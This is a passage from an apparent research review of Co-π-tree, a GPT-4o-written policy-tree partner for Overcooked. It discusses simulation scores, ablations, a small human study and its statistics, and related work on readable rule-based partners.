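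| Kitchen | FCP network | ProAgent | CausalPlan | Co-π-tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cramped Room | 175.8 / 170.3 | 171.0 / 168.3 | 174.5 / 170.2 | 182.3 / 180.1 |
| Coordination Ring | 136.3 / 137.5 | 151.0 / 143.3 | 155.7 / 152.0 | 165.9 / 162.1 |
| Counter Circuit | 42.5 / 37.5 | 108.3 / 106.0 | 108.8 / 104.9 | 117.8 / 116.0 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 141.3 / 170.0 | 256.7 / 228.3 | 250.4 / 228.6 | 274.6 / 239.1 |
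| Forced Coordination | 56.3 / 18.8 | 56.7 / 33.3 | 64.3 / 34.5 | 62.7 / 35.6 |
| Average of all ten | 108.6 | 142.3 | 144.4 | 153.6 |

The main result is a 35.4% improvement over the average of eight comparison agents, which include weak ones such as the human clone. Co-π-tree outperforms FCP by 41%, the best neural network (a later method called COLE) by 29%, and CausalPlan by only 6%.

These results suggest that a readable partner can play well. This tree was stronger than FCP in every row of the table, whereas the 2024 tree was much weaker than the FCP agent it was compared with. In Counter Circuit, where passing onions over the counter saves a long walk, the Co-π-tree team delivered almost six soups per game and the FCP team about two.

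But the tree format may not explain the lead over the networks. ProAgent and CausalPlan also beat the networks easily, and neither uses a policy tree. All three methods start with a language model that can interpret the written rules, and other software carries out their plans. A network has to learn both the recipe and how to move around from rewards. Training a network to choose between the same six actions, with the same software carrying them out, would show how much of the lead comes from leaving the movement to a program.

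Most of Co-π-tree's advantage over the networks came from the first drafts of its trees. Without any revision, the trees averaged 142.1 points, compared with COLE's 119.2, and the revisions added about 11 points.

The prediction tree's contribution is less certain. In one reduced version, GPT-4o still wrote a prediction tree, but the action tree didn't use its output. That version averaged 155.0, slightly more than the full method. Leaving out prediction altogether lowered the average to 145.1. Writing a tree to predict the other cook seems to have helped GPT-4o write better rules, but using the predictions during the game didn't raise the average with simulated cooks.

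### Forced Coordination and hand-off habits

Forced Coordination is the one layout where Co-π-tree didn't lead. CausalPlan scored slightly higher in the first position, and a population-trained network averaged 61.3 in the second, compared with Co-π-tree's 35.6. Revising the tree didn't help on this layout, since the first drafts averaged 66.8 in the first position and 35.8 in the second.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a tree built with one cook picks up that cook's hand-off habits, such as when to leave an onion on the counter. With a different cook, the same rule can produce a legal action at the wrong moment. Self-play agents had a similar problem in 2019, but with a tree, someone can at least look for the habit in the rules.

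Language models also settle on arbitrary conventions without any practice partner. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, asked five leading models to write programs for small cooperative games. Each program contained instructions for both players. Programs scored better when they controlled both players than when they played with a program written independently, even though the prompts had asked for code that would work with other programs.

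A newer model than GPT-4o might write a better partner, but this isn't certain. Hayler and colleagues had models choose their moves directly in one of these games, where a player can either pay to show the other the answer or send a free signal with no agreed meaning. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe option, paying to show the answer, far less often than the older GPT-5.2. The study paired models only with other models, so it doesn't show how well people would adapt to a partner whose code was written by a model.

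### Fewer queries and shorter delays

Zhang and colleagues report that Co-π-tree makes 77.7% fewer language-model queries and has 97.1% less delay per decision than the average of ProAgent and CausalPlan. An FCP network doesn't query a language model, so neither figure is an advantage over the black-box partners in the earlier human studies.

The procedure uses about four queries per round, or 40 for a finished tree, plus any code repairs. Playing with the finished tree requires no queries, so the more games people play, the more queries it saves. The delay figure covers only decisions during play, not the time spent building the tree.

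The short delay matters because people play Overcooked in real time. The researchers left ProAgent out of their human experiment because it was too slow for the web version of the game.

A tree can also be used in another kitchen without querying the language model again. In several cases, a tree built for one kitchen scored about as well in a second kitchen as a tree built for that kitchen. The trees contain no map positions, and the executor computes the routes. Transfer was weaker for Forced Coordination.

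### Twenty people and three versions of the tree

Zhang and colleagues recruited 20 volunteers aged 18 to 30 from a local university and assigned them to kitchens. Nearly all were new to Overcooked, so each had at least five practice rounds. They then played two games with each agent, one from each position, and the researchers averaged the two scores. The order of the agents was random within each kitchen.

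The agents were the full Co-π-tree and the two reduced versions, one with an action tree that ignored the prediction and one with no prediction tree. The experiment included no FCP network or other black-box partner. The researchers explain why they left out ProAgent and the human clone, but not the other networks. The evidence for Co-π-tree's lead over FCP therefore comes entirely from simulation.

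The full version had the highest average in all five kitchens, followed by the version that ignored the prediction. But in simulation, those two were about level. Zhang and colleagues suggest that predictions are less useful when the other cook is hard to interpret, as some trained networks may be. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to think that short programs can predict people. Its method has a language model write many candidate programs for a person's routine, then weighs them against what the person does. It was up to 50% more accurate than rival methods, including behaviour cloning. Co-π-tree has only one set of prediction rules and doesn't revise it during a game.

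The statistics need some caution because it is unclear how many people played in each kitchen. If each volunteer played in only one, there were about four per kitchen. The researchers used a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the rankings of two groups, and corrected for multiple comparisons. With four people per group, the exact form of this test can't give a p-value below 0.057 after correcting for two comparisons. The researchers still conclude that the full version was stronger in most comparisons, so people probably played in several kitchens.

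The test also assumes that the groups contain different people, although each volunteer played with all three agents. Comparing each person's scores across the agents would have controlled for differences in skill. The averages appear only in a chart, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

The protocol has no step in which participants see or edit a tree, so every agent was a black box to them. The only reported outcome is the score. The experiment suggests that using predictions makes a black-box partner better to play with, but it did not test whether reading or editing the rules helps.

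### Other people who played with model-written rules

*Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025) describes a larger human experiment with a related partner, DPT-Agent. The agent starts with a finite-state machine, a hand-written set of rules for switching between jobs. During the game, a language model writes short pieces of code that change those rules. The model also writes inferences about how the person plays, which serve roughly the same purpose as Co-π-tree's prediction tree, though that tree is written in advance.

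Seventy-one students took part, and the researchers excluded unusable data from 3 of them. Of the remaining 68, 36 played in one burger kitchen and 32 in another. Each person played two games with each of four agents, all driven by GPT-4o-mini. ReAct and Reflexion are established ways of prompting a model to plan its actions, and here they controlled hand-written rules in the same way. The table gives average scores with standard errors.

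| Agent | First kitchen | Second kitchen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReAct | 99.0 ± 9.9 | 115.0 ± 9.3 |
| Reflexion | 97.8 ± 7.2 | 119.7 ± 10.5 |
| DPT-Agent without beliefs about the person | 103.2 ± 7.1 | 152.0 ± 8.1 |
| Full DPT-Agent | 111.5 ± 5.4 | 160.6 ± 8.0 |

The paper calls the improvement from the beliefs significant, but it is only eight or nine points in each kitchen, about the size of the standard errors. In the second kitchen, people preferred the version without beliefs. As in the Co-π-tree experiment, no neural-network partner took part. Participants knew the four agents only by colour, so this study doesn't test the effect of readable rules either.

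When each agent worked alone in a kitchen, the finite-state machine outscored every language model that chose its actions directly, which is more evidence that simple rules can perform well.

*A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies in Human-Agent Teaming* (2026) compared rules with trained networks in a different task, using human participants. They had comparable outcomes with a partner that followed rules based on human behaviour and with partners trained by deep reinforcement learning. All the partners used the same model to control their movement, which may have hidden some differences. The result suggests that a rule-based partner can work about as well with people as a trained one, although people wrote these rules, rather than a language model.

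### Whether a non-programmer could follow the tree

The cleaned-up action tree has ten leaves and four levels, so it would fit within the limits of the 2024 editor if the editor could use the prediction as a feature. A person could plausibly study it between rounds. It is also a much richer policy than the two- and three-leaf trees people saw in the 2024 study.

The printed version is far harder to use. It has 13 main rules for actions and nine for predictions, with labels such as "any_pot_not_full". Most individual rules make sense once the reader knows the labels. But it is hard to tell which rule applies when several fit, because only a programmer would know to look for "elif" in the code.

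In *IF:CARGO*, Hsu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a puzzle game in which 24 players wrote if/then rules for robots in ordinary language. A language model translated the rules into commands, which the game carried out exactly. Players generally understood the model's role and could revise their strategies, but levels that depended on rule priority were more demanding.

Software could remove the nine redundant action rules without changing the policy, much as Paleja and colleagues did with contextual pruning. But people won't necessarily understand a shorter tree. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) measures readability by the number of leaves and acknowledges that only controlled user studies can validate this measure. The number of leaves also wouldn't reveal the impossible instruction to pick up an onion while holding a dish.

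*ReShap* (2026) describes a more direct test. Fifty people saw scenes from Ms. Pac-Man along with a tree that plays the game, and worked out which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded their answers, response times and trust. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) describes the same kind of test with 30 people, all trained in reinforcement learning. A test of Co-π-tree would need people without that training. Half of them could get the printed rules and half the cleaned-up version.

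Gu and colleagues propose that a language model could change a partner's readable policy after discussing a game with the person, so people may not need to edit the rules themselves. In *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (2025), ten people, four with no robot programming experience, used plain-language requests to revise a robot's plan for cleaning a tray. After each request, they rated whether the new plan matched it.

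The same approach could let a cook ask Co-π-tree to stop collecting onions while the soup is cooking. The cook would still need a way to check the change before the next round, because GPT-4o's own revisions included an action that the partner couldn't carry out.
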